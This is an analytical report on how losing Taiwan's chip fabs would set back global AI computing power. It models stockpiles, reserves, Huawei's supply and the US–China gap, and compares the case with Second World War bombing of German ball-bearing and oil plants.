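| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $11.3 billion | 1.4 |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 1.7 |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.9 billion | 0.9 |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion | 3.9 |

Only Nvidia's finished goods could go to customers without further work, and they covered less than a month. Sales then grew, and the same goods would have covered about three weeks of the next quarter. Raw materials tripled in six months while finished goods fell, which suggests that the company was buying parts ahead of the Rubin launch and shipping chips as soon as they were ready. Much of the work in process is probably in Taiwan.

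Nvidia's supply commitments are far larger than its inventory, but they are for goods and capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver, so they are not a stockpile. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July, mostly for memory and manufacturing capacity. Memory alone accounted for $160 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). By November the commitments had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If TSMC's plants were destroyed, the orders placed there would produce nothing. Korean memory might keep arriving, but nobody could make the processors that need it.

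TSMC reported about 74 days of inventory in the autumn of 2025. That figure covers all its products, and much of the stock is unfinished wafers in the Taiwanese fabs that a war would stop.

Cloud companies don't publish how many AI chips they have yet to switch on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said around the start of November 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Others seemed to have no such surplus. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it, according to Stratechery. By January 2026 chips had become scarcer than power, so the number of idle servers had probably fallen. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive's coverage of the July quarter,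 so large stocks are unlikely to build up by themselves.

The table below combines these pieces for a sudden loss of Taiwan. It treats Nvidia's ratios as typical of the industry. The two server rows and the last column are assumptions.

| Stock | Months of output before the loss | Months usable in the first half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished wafers in fabs | 3 | Almost none |
| Dies, memory and part-finished chips | 2 to 3 | Almost none, for lack of packaging |
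| Packaged chips | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Servers in assembly or transit | 1 | 0.8 |
| Servers awaiting power | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Stocks would therefore cover roughly two months of normal deliveries, though anything from one to three months is plausible. In the middle case of the replacement curves, substitute plants make only about half a month's worth of normal deliveries in the whole first year. Stocks would supply about four times as many chips that year, but most of the stocks would be gone within the first few months.

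### What China stored and what Huawei built with it

China's stocks were much larger for its size, because its companies expected a cut-off. The fullest account, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), estimated that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. An earlier report, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, put the number at more than 2 million. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so the first estimate is enough for about 1.45 million chips and the second for about 1 million.

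The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, after the plan had leaked in August, and required full compliance by the end of December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, including 7 million that Samsung sent between the announcement and enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Dies were initially slightly scarcer than memory, so the two stocks together could make about 1.45 million chips, or nearly two years of output at Huawei's 2025 rate. Huawei itself judged that its stored HBM would last a year, according to TrendForce's summary of a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

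According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei used these stocks to ship about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. They expected shipments to fall sharply in 2026 as the foreign memory ran out. They forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce only about 2 million memory stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

That forecast now looks too low. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026:

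| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stock, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei got around much of the shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it suits only some kinds of work. All 1.5 million chips together have the computing power of about 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, which is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce this year. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the foreign stock by the end of 2026.

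The stockpile therefore supported Huawei for about two years, long enough for it to change its designs and for CXMT to start making HBM. The stockpile was large enough only because Huawei had months of warning about the controls. A government that publicly threatens a rival's fabs gives the same kind of warning, and the rival can use the time to build a stockpile.

China may also have a surplus of domestically made dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million in 2025, while the chips Huawei shipped that year needed about 1.5 million. If that forecast was right, at least a million dies were left over, enough for 500,000 910C chips. Losing SMIC would then have little immediate effect on the supply of 910Cs, but it would soon stop production of the newer 950 series, which uses different dies.

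Chinese companies have stockpiled machines as well. American controls often take effect months before the matching Japanese and Dutch ones, and Patel and colleagues describe buyers using the gap to rush-order years' worth of equipment. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on tools, some for its own fabs and some to copy. Machines stored away from the fabs could survive a strike and shorten a rebuild. Stocks of spare parts are harder to judge because no reliable public count exists. Fabs need spares constantly, and a plant without them would gradually lose output even if nobody attacked it.

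### How much compute is installed, and where

Epoch AI expects the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 to equal about 23 million H100s. If output has grown 2.5-fold a year, roughly its recent pace, all the Nvidia chips made through 2026 equal 23 / (1 − 1/2.5), or about 38 million H100s. Chips designed by Google, Amazon and others add to this total.

Because growth is so fast, most installed compute is new. With steady growth of 2.5-fold a year, all the compute ever made equals 12 / ln(2.5) months, or about 13 months, of production at the current rate.

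Most installed computing power is far from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than 70% of the world's deployed computing power in 2025. Another study that year, covering only large AI clusters, estimated the US share at about 75% and China's at about 15%. A war that closed every fab in Taiwan would leave nearly all of these machines undamaged.

Suppose the world's installed AI computing power is 100 on the day Taiwan's fabs stop, and 5% of chips fail for good each year. Two months of stock would add 15 and substitute plants about 4. By this rough calculation, the total after a year would be about 114, slightly more than before the attack but less than half of the 250 expected without the war.

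Anyone who wants to halt AI development, rather than slow its growth, therefore has to deal with the chips that already exist. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would have governments locate these chips and track new ones, and would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It would also prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that limit in about a month, and the world has the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s.

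### How long AI chips last

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Over 54 days, a training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about 200 of them, equivalent to about 8% of the chips a year. A restart or repair fixes many such faults, so the share of chips that fail for good is probably lower, and the 5% used above is a guess. Even if 8% failed for good each year, about 72% of the chips would still work after four years without replacements, compared with 81% at 5%.

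In their accounts, Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over about six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI was developing so quickly. Critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that two or three years would be more honest, because better chips soon make old ones uneconomic. If better chips stopped arriving, companies would keep the old ones until they broke.

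There is some evidence that installed chips can stay in use for years. In November 2025 Nvidia told investors that its installed chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020, were fully in use, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Nvidia has an interest in making its chips sound durable, but a shortage would give owners a strong reason to keep them running.

Electricity costs would not force installed chips out of use either. An H100, including its share of server and cooling power, draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about $1,000 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a B300, one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, costs roughly $40,000.

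The greater loss is the work that newer chips would have done. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. If that holds in practice, a data centre that had to keep its Blackwells instead of switching to Rubin as planned would get less than a fifth of the work it expected from the same power supply. And because the installed chips are in full use, a company that needed more computing for one project after the fabs stopped would have to take it from another.

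### What a chip reserve would cost

Governments store oil, grain and metals, and could keep a reserve of AI chips in the same way. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a strategic national reserve of computing power made sense, while discussing governments building and owning AI infrastructure. Chips in government data centres would be in use from the start, so this reserve would be closer to a public cloud than to a stockpile. It would give a government its own computing power in a crisis, but would increase the world's total only if the orders led TSMC to build more capacity.

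A stockpile of unused chips could cover a shortage for a time, as Toyota's did. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips, which let it keep producing for longer than its rivals in the 2021 shortage. But car chips are well suited to stockpiling, because they are cheap and the same model stays in use for years.

AI chips are expensive and soon outdated. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so a reserve equal to six months of those sales would cost about $215 billion. That is about 80% of TSMC's official investment in Arizona, and it excludes other companies' chips and the buildings and power needed to put the reserve into use. Several allied governments could share the cost, but they would have to agree beforehand on who could draw on the reserve first.

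The reserve would also shrink relative to new output. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, a reserve equal to six months of output today would equal 2.4 months of output after one year and about one month after two. This matters most to a government that wants to keep pace with a growing rival. A reserve meant to keep existing military or hospital systems running would remain useful for longer, because the workload of those systems would change much less.

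Keeping the reserve at six months would take a large share of production. All the AI chips ever made equal about 13 months of current output, so a permanent six-month reserve would hold about 46% of them idle. Selling old chips and buying new ones would keep the stock modern but wouldn't reduce that share. Setting aside 10% of production every year would never build a reserve of more than about 1.3 months. With supply short until at least 2028, companies could otherwise put every stored chip to work immediately.

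### Whether to store chips, parts or machines

Storing parts is much cheaper. The die figures below are based on $18,000 per wafer and 60 good dies per wafer, and the memory figure is a rough estimate.

| Stored item | Cost per chip | Needed before use | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | About $40,000 | Servers and power | Fast |
| Dies | About $600 | Memory and packaging | Fast |
| HBM | A few thousand dollars | Dies and packaging | Fast, and may not fit newer chips |
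| Tools and spare parts | Varies widely | Buildings, staff and materials | Slow |

Stockpiled dies would be of little use after a loss of Taiwan, even at 1.5% of the price of a finished chip, because packaging would be the bottleneck. A government could also get more dies by taking wafers from phones, but other industries have little CoWoS capacity to give up. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI.

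Stockpiling memory makes sense for a country that expects to lose access to it, as China did, but the stock can go out of date. Most of Huawei's Samsung stock is an older type of HBM that doesn't suit the 950DT, so Huawei has to keep making the 910C to use it up. The United States and its allies would have less reason to stockpile memory for a war confined to Taiwan, because Korean supply would remain intact.

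Finished chips are the only stored item that would help much in the first year. For the second year, packaging machines outside Taiwan would probably do more per dollar, because they ease the tightest limit and stay useful for several generations of chips. Spare EUV machines are harder to justify while ASML makes so few, since storing one would keep it out of a working fab. Storing packaging tools has the same drawback to a lesser degree. A packaging line already running in Arizona would be more useful in an emergency than the same machines in crates, because its staff would know how to use them.

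## Calculating how much chip production an AI programme can lose

How much chip production an AI programme can lose depends on its goal and deadline. A company that only wants to keep its current services running could manage for years with almost no new chips. One that plans to more than double its computing power next year could hardly spare any. A small model quantifies the difference.

### A model with five quantities

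- K is installed compute on the day of the strike.
- P is the flow of new chips on that day, in computing power per year.
- g is the factor by which the flow grows each year.
- s is the share of the flow that the strike removes.
- b is a reserve of finished chips, in years of output at the rate P.

The results depend heavily on g, and the best current figure is about 2.5. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Google's chips showed no lull, since Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch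 AI's *AI chips*.

If the flow has always grown at this rate and every chip still works, installed compute equals the 13 months of current output given earlier:

K = P / ln g = P / 0.916 = 1.09P

where ln is the natural logarithm. Actual sales fit this fairly well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and about 16 million a quarter earlier. Four million in a quarter is 16 million a year, so the stock was 1.25 years of output counting every chip sold. It was one year of output counting only the 16 million that were probably running.

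### The first two years after a strike

Without a strike, K grows to 2.5K in a year. Suppose that after a strike the surviving plants go on producing at their old rate but stop growing. Installed compute after T years, as a share of what it would have been, is

[1 + ln g × ((1 − s)T + b)] / g^T

| Production lost | Reserve | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 40% | 16% |
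| 90% | None | 44% | 19% |
| Half | None | 58% | 31% |
| None, but growth stops | None | 77% | 45% |
| All | Six months | 58% | 23% |

A programme that loses no production still ends the first year 23% short if its output stops growing. A six-month reserve makes up for half of a total loss in the first year but is soon used up, whereas surviving plants keep producing.

The damage can also be measured as a delay. Suppose all output stops for a year and then resumes at its old rate. Reaching 2.5K takes 1.5K of new chips, or 1.5 × 1.09 = 1.64 years of output. Including the year without output, the world reaches 2.5K after 2.64 years instead of one.

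Losing Taiwan would cause a longer delay, because output would come back gradually. If output followed the replacement curves, two months of stock were available and no chips failed, the world would reach 2.5K after about 4.1 years in the middle case and 3.3 years in the high case. In the low case it would take about six years, assuming output kept rising at the same pace after the fourth year. The loss would therefore set computing power back by two to five years, with three years as the best single guess.

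### Tolerable loss for three goals

Tolerable loss is the largest share of production a programme can lose and still meet a stated goal by a stated date. If the goal needs R times today's installed compute after T years, rearranging the formula gives

tolerable s = 1 + b/T − (R − 1)/(T ln g)

A result above 1 means the programme could lose all its chip production and still meet its target. A negative result means even full output at the old rate would fall short. A programme that insists on its planned 2.5-fold growth in one year, with no reserve, gets −0.64, so it cannot tolerate any loss.

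*Keeping present services running* requires only enough new chips to replace those that fail. If 5% fail each year, replacements take 5% of K, which is 5.5% of a year's output, so the tolerable loss is about 95%. Even if all production were lost, a stock of two months' output would cover about three years of failures. Customers would still notice, because they expect to use more AI every year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If new chips had stopped arriving at the start of that year, the capacity to run agents at the end of it would have been about 22% of what it actually was.

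*Training the next model on time.* Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Suppose a company trained its last model on 10% of its chips over three months, and its next model, due to start training in a year, needs five times as much computing. If the company received no new chips during that year, it could still train the model in three months by using half of the chips it has. If it could spare only a quarter of its chips, it would need twice its current computing capacity (2K), and even full chip production at the old rate would give it only 1.92K.

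The model after that, a year later, would need 25 times as much computing as the last one. If the company used half of its chips for a six-month run, it would need 2.5K by the end of the second year and could tolerate a loss of 18%. A strike could thus leave the next model on schedule and delay the following one by years. An observer who looked only at the next release might wrongly conclude that the strike had failed.

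Suppose the leading AI programme has ten times its rival's installed compute and then gets no new chips, while the rival's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. The rival catches up in about 2.5 years (ln 10 / ln 2.5). If some of the leader's chip production survives, the lead lasts longer. The table shows how much production the leader could lose and still be ahead on a given date.

| Lead at the start | Ahead after two years | After three years | After four years |
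|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100% | 80% | 21% |
| 7.2 times | 100% | 57% | Not possible |
| 5 times | 86% | 23% | Not possible |

### How long the American lead over China would last

The current ratio of US to Chinese AI computing power is closer to seven than ten. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China would close this 7.2-fold gap in about 2.2 years if its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and that of the United States stayed constant.

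Smuggling makes the ratio uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. If the rest of that total is held fixed, the range implies an American lead of roughly five to nine times, or 1.8 to 2.4 years. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI's estimates exclude. These rented chips narrow the gap in peacetime, but the United States and its allies would probably cut off access in a war.

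The assumption that China would keep growing 2.5-fold is weaker than the ratio, because a war that closed Taiwan's fabs would also end China's supply of Nvidia chips, legal or smuggled. On paper at least, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but only in the year before Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* appeared. Much of China's existing stock still came from imports.

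As a rough calculation, suppose the world has the equivalent of 50 million H100s at the end of 2026, of which the United States has 36 million and China has 5 million. Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. If Huawei were China's only source and its output grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need about 3.4 years to reach 36 million.

Huawei may grow much more slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if it gets no foreign memory. If Nvidia's output would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 is about 1.4 million H100s. Huawei would then be growing only 28% a year, and at that pace China would need almost nine years to catch up with the United States, even if the United States did not grow at all. By then other fabs would have replaced most of Taiwan's lost output.

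But Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will make in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. On the same assumption about Nvidia, that is about 16 million H100s in one year, enough for China to pass the frozen American total in 2029. How long the American lead lasted after a loss of Taiwan would therefore depend a good deal on whether Korean memory reached China.

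The relation K = 1.09P doesn't hold for China, because so much of its stock came from abroad. If China has chips equivalent to 5 million H100s and expects 2.2 million more from Huawei next year, losing all of Huawei's production would leave it with 69% of the computing power it expected. With a stock of 3 million, it would have 58%. Both figures exclude imports. A strike on Chinese fabs would therefore cut China's expected computing power by a smaller share in the first year than the loss of Taiwan would cut America's.

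### Failing chips and faster growth

Chip retirements change the first-year results very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals because most of the stock is less than two years old. If 5% of chips fail each year, with or without a strike, a programme that loses all production has 38% of its expected compute after a year, compared with 40% if no chips fail. Even with a 20% failure rate, it has 32%.

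The growth rate makes more difference. Epoch AI found that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The leading companies' capacity has grown faster, with OpenAI's computing power growing about fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth | All production lost | Half lost | Growth stops | Time to close a 7.2-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 67% | 85% | 2.8 years |
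| 2.5-fold | 40% | 58% | 77% | 2.2 years |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 48% | 66% | 1.7 years |
| 4-fold | 25% | 42% | 60% | 1.4 years |

The percentages are shares of expected compute after one year. The faster a programme expects to grow, the more of that compute a strike would take away, so a threat to fabs would deter a government more if it believes AI is about to accelerate than if it expects the boom to end soon.

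### Whether better algorithms make up for missing chips

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and they could continue to do so with the chips they already have. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that it grows about elevenfold a year, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 1.5, larger investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3.

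With 2.5-fold growth in chips and threefold progress in algorithms, a programme would have 7.5 times its present effective compute in a year. If it gets no new chips but its algorithms improve as before, it reaches that level after ln 7.5 / ln 3, or 1.8 years. A total loss of production therefore delays the first year's goal by ten months, whereas in the model without algorithmic progress the programme would never reach it.

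Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold progress a year. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly savings in computing from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes the method as quite unreliable. The delay would be 11 months at 2.7-fold progress a year and six months at sixfold.

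All of these delays are underestimates if progress in algorithms depends on new chips, and some evidence suggests it does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from better algorithms are much larger at large scale. Most of the gains at 2023 levels of computing came from replacing an older network design with the transformer. At very small scale, ten years of progress may have cut the computing needed by only a factor of 20, less than hardware improved in the same period. A programme whose training runs stopped growing would therefore miss some of the gains that come with scale.

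Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the dependence explicit. They model the time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI agent completes half the time. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, and A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

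where E is the computing power spent on experiments and β and λ are positive constants. As long as E grows steadily, A grows at a proportional rate. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. If E stops growing altogether, A still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, within which the algorithms stay the same while the amount of computing changes. The time horizon rose with computing power at about the same rate across families and tests, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider two families decisive. OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025 slowed after about 2028. Under those plans, the model predicted that agents would be able to do a month-long task half the time in 2033 instead of 2029.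 That slowdown is far milder than the one that losing Taiwan's chip production would cause.

The main objection is that the equation leaves out research labour. If AI agents can do the research themselves, algorithms might improve quickly without more chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules this out by assumption. OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their spending on coding agents every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI, so labour is becoming less scarce. But the agents run on the same chips as the experiments. A middle assumption is that halting new chips would halve the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold, and the programme would then reach its one-year goal after 3.7 years.

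Better algorithms do less to help a country keep its lead. Rivals learn of many improvements within months, from publications, released models or staff who change jobs, and an improvement that both sides use does not change the ratio between them.

### Moving chips to the most important work

In the example above, a company raised the share of its chips used for training from 10% to 50%. That fivefold increase equals about 1.8 years of normal growth and needs no new chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company that rents chips at that rate needs paying customers, and taking half of its capacity away from them would be hard to sustain without government money.

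Chips can also move between companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. If those two went from 20% to 80%, they would quadruple their computing power, which is equivalent to a year and a half of normal growth. Their share is already rising every year, so the possible gain from reallocation is shrinking. In Epoch AI's illustration, where they grow a third faster than the world, they reach 80% within about five years even without a war.

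Chips gained this way may be in the wrong place. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, partly because large models are easier to train at a large site. A company that took over chips in 20 buildings would have to train across all of them or move the hardware.

Government priority could have an even larger effect on a favoured programme. Suppose a company normally takes 15% of the world's new AI chips, and a strike cuts world production to 10% of its normal level. If the government gives all the remaining chips to that company, it loses only a third of its normal supply, while everyone else gets no new chips. The fall in world production is therefore a poor guide to how much a national AI project would lose.

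The US government already ranks chip customers to some extent. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters who want a licence to sell H200s to China must show that the sales won't reduce the capacity available to American buyers. In an emergency, the government would also have few owners to deal with, since five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the armed forces, hospitals and banks would want chips too, and the first year's surviving output, about 4% of normal in the middle case, would meet little of the demand.

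### How AI forecasts have treated a war over Taiwan

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030 if investment continues. Like many forecasts of AI progress, this one extends current trends. It is a reasonable reading of them, but it would not hold if Taiwan's chip production were lost.

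The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises forecasters for assuming that any war over Taiwan would be about AI. In *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in computing power. The essay argues that China could well act earlier and for other reasons. When it was published, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead after an invasion, because China also depends on Taiwan, and calls for a model of how fast each country could rebuild. The Huawei calculation above is a crude attempt at part of such a model, and it mostly supports the essay.

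The most detailed earlier estimate is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), where transformative AGI means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 if the world was on course for such AI, and a 75% chance that the war would delay it past 2042. Together, these give a 30% chance of such a delay. Taiwan accounted for most of the 40%. Six experienced forecasters had put the chance of a deadly conflict there at 14% over five years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended to 36% over 15 years.

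They expected TSMC's output to take years to replace, for much the same reasons given earlier. Readers objected that this overstated Taiwan's importance, since Samsung was perhaps one generation behind TSMC and Intel two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its graphics chips. The two replied that AI would still be possible without TSMC, but that losing TSMC would delay it by a handful of years.

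The objection is stronger than it was in 2023 because there are more advanced fabs outside Taiwan, but it leaves out packaging. A delay of two to five years still looks right for computing power, which is consistent with the estimate of "a handful of years".

The 75% figure has held up less well. A three-year delay makes an event miss a deadline only if it was due in the last three years before the deadline. If transformative AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2042, a three-year delay would push it past 2042 in about 3 of 13 cases, or 23%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to arrive late in the period, if at all, and to need enormous numbers of chips, which explains much of the difference. Someone who expects it around 2030 should put the chance of it slipping past 2042 much lower, although a war could still change which country develops it first.

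## What past attacks on factories and laboratories achieved

The estimate that losing Taiwan would set AI computing power back by two to five years depends on assumptions about repair, stockpiles and substitutes. Military planners who made similar assumptions about other industries often misjudged how quickly the victim would recover. Each case below covers how concentrated production was, what the attack destroyed, what made up for the loss, how long the delay lasted, and whether the victim changed its policy.

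### The ball-bearing raids on Schweinfurt

In 1943 American planners hoped to cripple German arms production by destroying the supply of a single component, ball bearings, which let moving parts turn with little friction. The German aircraft industry alone used 2.4 million a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (2010). Plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), the American government's study of the bombing, or nearly two-thirds, according to the magazine. By either estimate, Germany depended less on Schweinfurt for ball bearings than the world now depends on Taiwan for advanced packaging.

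The first raid, on 17 August, cut Schweinfurt's output in September to 35% of its earlier level. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that ball-bearing production fell by 38%. The two figures are consistent if Speer meant the whole country. Schweinfurt made between half and two-thirds of Germany's supply, so losing 65% of its output would have cut national production by 33% to 43%.

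Estimates of the damage from the second raid, on 14 October, differ far more. Speer said it destroyed 67% of Schweinfurt's capacity, and Allied analysts thought at the time that more than half of Germany's capacity was gone. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history, puts the damage to machines at only 10%, although it hit critical departments. The Survey found that raids of this kind usually harmed buildings much more than the machines inside, so a factory that looked wrecked from the air could restart fairly soon. This would help a fab much less, because chipmaking machines need a clean room, while a lathe can run under a patched roof.

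The attackers couldn't sustain their raids on Schweinfurt. They lost 36 of 200 bombers in August and 60 of 291 in October, and didn't return for four months.

Germany relied partly on its stocks of bearings in the meantime. Speer recalled that they would last six to eight weeks, and that factories sent men with knapsacks to collect whatever bearings were ready each day. Because production had fallen by only 38%, stocks equal to six to eight weeks of normal use could cover the shortfall for 16 to 21 weeks. The world's stock of AI chips equals about two months of deliveries and would last little longer than that, because losing Taiwan would stop nearly all production at once.

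Direct exports from neutral Sweden made up only about 10% of Germany's ball bearing supplies. *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?* (Golson, 2012) attributes about 58% of German supplies to Swedish companies, but most of that came from their subsidiaries inside Germany, including plants in Schweinfurt.

Redesign and dispersal did more. Engineers changed equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could. The government gave one official unlimited priority in requisitioning workers and materials, and he spread production over many smaller sites. Speer had been unable to disperse production straight after the August raid because moving the machines would have stopped the remaining output.

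Production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944, about a year after the first raid and despite further attacks. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

It is still disputed whether a quick return to Schweinfurt would have changed that verdict. According to the official history, the Survey thought the shortage might have become critical if the bombers had followed up their two raids. Speer said after the war that continuous attacks would have stopped armaments production within four months. That seems too fast, since many machines could use plain bearings and the change needed no new factories. Golson gives Speer some support, though, by concluding that Germany could have overcome a loss of Swedish bearings only through long-term industrial changes. The Survey's verdict therefore applies to two heavy raids followed by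 a pause, and is little evidence of what a sustained campaign would have done.

German aircraft plants recovered even more easily. American bombers hit every known plant during the last week of February 1944 or soon after, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Unlike the makers of AI chips, the German aircraft industry had a great deal of unused capacity.

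### Why the oil campaign succeeded

Germany's synthetic oil industry was also concentrated. Thirteen plants made most of the country's synthetic fuel. They also made nearly all of its aviation gasoline, and three newer plants made the rest. The Allies began attacking the plants in May 1944, when they controlled the air and could return as often as they needed to. Output from the synthetic plants fell from about 310,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September.

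The Survey's account of Leuna, the largest plant, shows why the attacks had to continue:

| Attacks on Leuna in 1944 | What the repair crews achieved |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Partial operation in about 10 days |
| 28 May | Restart on 3 June, 75% of capacity by early July |
| 7 July | Restart in two days, 53% by 19 July |
| 20 July | Restart in three days, 35% by 27 July |
| Seven between 28 July and 7 October | Restart on 14 October, 28% by 20 November |
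| Six in November and December | 15% in January 1945 |

During the Second World War, Germany used up to 350,000 men to repair, rebuild and disperse its oil plants. These workers could restart a plant within days, but the plants were too large and complex to break up into small workshops, and the war ended before the underground replacements were ready. It took 22 attacks over the course of a year to hold the Leuna plant to an average of 9% of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

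The loss spread to other industries. Two of the plants had also made 60% of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which goes into explosives and fertiliser. The largest synthetic rubber factory shut down because it needed hydrogen from Leuna. Fuel stocks were almost gone after six months, and the German army began its December offensive in the west without enough fuel to finish it, counting on capturing Allied supplies.

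A fab is more like the synthetic fuel plant at Leuna than a bearing factory, because its work can't be divided among small workshops. It would also take far longer to replace. The four-month pause in bombing that saved the bearing industry would make little difference to an owner who needed four years to build and ramp up a new plant. But a fab with only light damage might recover within weeks, as some have after earthquakes. The bombing record therefore supports expecting a long delay only if the fabs are destroyed.

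Even the oil campaign did not persuade Germany's leaders to surrender. They kept fighting with less and less fuel until Allied armies had occupied the country.

### Olson on essential goods

The economist Mancur Olson used the bearing raids to argue against the idea that an economy has "essential" goods whose loss would cripple it. As Mark Harrison explains in a column for VoxEU, Olson held that only some uses of a good are essential. Germany had been putting ball bearings in many machines where plain bearings would do. When the supply fell, it kept the ball bearings for the machines that needed them and moved workers and equipment from elsewhere to make more. It produced less of other things as a result, but arms production hardly suffered.

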